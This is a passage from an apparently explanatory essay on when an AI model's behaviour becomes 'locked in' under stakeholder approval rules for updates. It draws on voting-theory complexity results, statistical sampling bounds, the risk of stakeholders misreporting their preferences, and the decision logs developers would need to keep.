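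If the assistant is at (6, 0), no weights work, because every ideal has at least 2 for explanations. We can also prove this briefly by naming a direction that suits everybody, in this case fuller explanations. Such a direction exists whenever the program has no solution, though the developer may still be unable to move the assistant that way.

For other approval rules, we solve one program for each smallest winning coalition, and the incumbent is locked in only if every program has a solution. "O and at least two reviewers" needs three programs. The program for O, B and C has no solution for the assistant at (5, 4), so the assistant is not locked in under that rule. A simple majority of five needs ten programs, which is still easy, but a simple majority of 101 needs about 2 × 10^29.

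### Why majority rule is harder to check

Bartholdi, Narasimhan and Tovey (1991), in *Recognizing majority-rule equilibrium in spatial voting games*, proved that deciding whether some point can beat a given incumbent by majority is NP-complete when voters judge behaviours by distance and every point is available. A winning candidate is easy to verify once found, but no known method decides every case in a reasonable time when there are many voters and many respects in which behaviours can differ. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

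The incumbent can lose if some direction of change is less than 90 degrees from the directions towards more than half of the voters' ideals, because a small enough step that way helps all of those voters. Finding a direction this close to at least a given number of points is called the open hemisphere problem, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-complete. In their proof, Bartholdi and colleagues convert any such problem into a vote by adding voters who like the incumbent best, until the required number is exactly a majority.

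Producing a winning candidate and counting the votes is enough to prove that an incumbent can lose. There is in general no comparably short proof that an incumbent is unbeatable, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. A developer who knew that its system was locked in under majority rule might therefore be unable to convince anyone else, whereas under unanimity it could do so by publishing the weights.

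It is easier to find and test a single behaviour. Bartholdi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a "best bet", a point that is unbeatable if any point is. With an odd number of voters, this is the median of their ideals in each respect. For the three reviewers it is (6, 4), but the evaluator and the customer both prefer (5, 4.5), so no behaviour is locked in when any two of the three can approve an update.

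An incumbent that is nobody's ideal is also easy to test. It is unbeatable exactly when all the voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to change it in opposite directions, much as in Plott's condition. With an odd number of voters, someone is always left over, so some alternative can always beat such an incumbent. The hard cases are therefore those where the incumbent is at least one voter's ideal. This could easily happen with a learned system, because its developer may have trained it until satisfied with the result.

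When behaviours vary in only two or three respects, an older algorithm is practical even for large electorates. Ignoring a smaller factor, its work grows as n^(d − 1) for n voters and d respects. For 1,000 voters, that gives a million for three respects and 10^57 for twenty. The yolk's radius is zero exactly when an unbeatable point exists, but calculating the radius is also hard in general. *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing the yolk in fixed dimension* (1992) provides a fast method only when the number of respects is fixed. Even the Nakamura number is hard to calculate if the voters have different weights.

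These results matter more for a ballot of thousands of users than for a panel of five. They also concern the worst case, and Bartholdi and colleagues accept that hard cases may be rare. Still, they suggest that an incumbent can survive majority rule just because finding an alternative that beats it takes too long. Such an incumbent would look locked in to its users even though it is not.

A yes-or-no answer can also be too crude, since reviewers may want a clear improvement before they accept a change, which gives the incumbent a head start. For behaviours that vary in two respects, *A finite exact algorithm for epsilon-core membership in two dimensions* (Tovey, 2010) shows how to work out whether an incumbent with a given head start could still lose. Repeating the calculation with different head starts gives the smallest one that would make the incumbent safe, which measures how close it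 is to being locked in.

### Sampling candidates

If a developer cannot list its candidates or describe them as points, it can draw some at random, for instance by varying the training data, and submit each one to the parties for review. If every sampled candidate fails, probably only a small share of all candidates would pass.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact limit. If n independent trials all come out the same way, then with confidence 1 − α the chance of the other result is at most:

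*1 − α^(1/n)*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the limit is close to 3/n, so if 300 independent candidates all fail, the share that would pass is below about 1%. Carter and Woolson warn against treating such a result as proof of absence. In their example, finding no hearing loss in seven patients shows only, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 31% of patients would suffer it.

Even if fewer than 1% of steps please every party, that may be more than enough for a developer. For example, when eight parties' gradients are at right angles, a random small step has a 1 in 256 chance of pleasing all eight. The last column shows how often a sample would miss every such step.

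| Candidates drawn, all rejected | Share that would pass, with 95% confidence | Chance of this result if 1 in 256 would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | below 9.5% | 89% |
| 100 | below 3.0% | 68% |
| 300 | below 1.0% | 31% |
| 766 | below 0.4% | 5% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | less than 0.001% |

The 300 rejections would not show that the system was stuck, because a developer who knew the eight gradients could add them up and find a step that everybody wanted at the first attempt. Deliberate search is therefore the better way to show that an incumbent is not locked in. Random sampling gives a limit on the share of candidates that would pass, which search cannot do because its candidates are not a random selection.

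The limit also requires independent draws. If the 300 candidates are thirty small variations on each of ten training runs, and variations on the same run pass or fail together, the developer effectively has ten draws and the limit is 26%.

### What a sample can guarantee

A developer can use the same kind of sample to choose a new behaviour. Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, define a "PAC Condorcet winner", where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It is a candidate that a randomly drawn rival would beat by majority with a probability below ε. If majority preferences never cycle, the developer can draw a sample, hold a vote between each pair and choose the candidate that no other beats. To limit the chance of a wrong choice to δ, it needs about this many candidates:

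*(1/ε) × log(1/δ)*

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, this is again 300. Majorities don't cycle on the scale of refusals. In settings where they do, every candidate in the sample may lose to another. A larger sample, whose size grows with 1/ε², is still enough to estimate how often each candidate would lose.

The proportional veto core requires larger samples, because whether a group can block an option depends on the share of alternatives that the group prefers. Chooi and colleagues show that identifying an acceptable option can take far more draws than obtaining one. With ε at 0.05, about 60 draws are enough to include an acceptable option 95% of the time, but their method for picking one out with the same confidence uses about 48,000. The hardest cases take many draws because the answer depends on whether an alternative comes up slightly more or slightly less than half the time. In their simulations,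 samples of 20 voters and 20 statements did very well, so the figure of 48,000 mostly reflects the worst case. A panel of four doesn't have this difficulty when it reviews updates, because four votes settle whether a candidate passes.

All these guarantees depend on how the developer draws the candidates. Chooi and colleagues describe an infinite series of alternatives in which everybody prefers each one to the one before, but each is half as likely to be drawn as the one before. If the incumbent is the tenth in the series, everybody prefers infinitely many alternatives to it, yet together they come up only once in 1,024 draws. A sample of 300 would miss them all about 75% of the time. A sample of any size can show only that this way of producing candidates rarely yields one that would pass, not that the incumbent is locked in.

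### Mistaken and dishonest answers

Parties can misreport their preferences by accident. Suppose each answer in the main example has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. With x, y and z on the list, there is a 21% chance that at least one of them will appear to pass, even though q is locked in. If w is available, there is a 14% chance that it will appear to fail. The real risk for w is probably higher, because O gains only half a point from it and people are more likely to misjudge close comparisons.

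A candidate that wrongly appears to pass does little harm, since the developer can ask again or hold a real vote. A good candidate that wrongly appears to fail is harder to notice among hundreds of others. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies when a developer finds no candidate that passes. If eight parties must all consent and each answers correctly 95% of the time, only 66% of the candidates that should pass will appear to. After 300 failures, the upper limit on the share that would pass is then 1.5% instead of 1%.

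Parties may also misreport on purpose. A party has no reason to vote against its own preference in a single binding vote, but a questionnaire is not binding. O could claim to accept x to look cooperative, especially if it suspects that the developer's board will use the results to decide whose veto to remove. The board could discourage this by promising a binding vote on any candidate that a winning coalition claims to support. O would then have to accept x or openly go back on its answer.

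A binding vote does not expose false refusals. A customer that wants a bigger discount may claim to dislike an update that would suit it. One false ideal can also mislead the geometric check. Suppose the assistant is at (6, 1), and all four parties would like slightly fuller explanations. If the security team gives its ideal as (9, 0) instead of (9, 2), the hull stretches to include (6, 1), and the assistant appears locked in under unanimity. Comparing the team's answers with its past votes might reveal the lie.

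### The records a developer would need

Such comparisons are possible only if the developer has kept a record of how each party voted. For each rejected candidate, the log should include the incumbent at the time, the approval rule, and which parties supported the candidate, opposed it or were indifferent. If the log contains only the result, nobody can work out whether the candidate would have passed under a different rule.

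The developer also needs each party's reasons and a copy of the candidate, or at least what it needs to reproduce it. If an objection about cost or a faulty benchmark later no longer applies, the parties can vote again without waiting for new training. If the candidates are a sample, the log should also include how the developer generated them and how many it discarded before asking any party.

The most important candidates to log may be those that never came to a vote. Suppose only O can propose updates, and it never proposes x, which all three reviewers want. The log then shows that y failed because A and B opposed it, and that z failed because B and C did. An outsider would probably blame the evaluator, B, who opposed both, because nothing in the log shows that O vetoed x by not proposing it. A developer that logs only formal proposals will therefore tend to understate its own part in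 any lock-in.

Public accounts seldom include enough detail to check whether a behaviour is locked in. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI's reasons for holding it back, but not who inside the company supported or opposed its release, or which other updates the company had considered.

None of the studies of AI review discussed earlier ran the check on a deployed model. Ali's experiment came closest, but its reviewers judged single decisions, not updates. An outsider would need the developer's log to run the check, though evaluators with an employee's access, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, may be able to ask for one.
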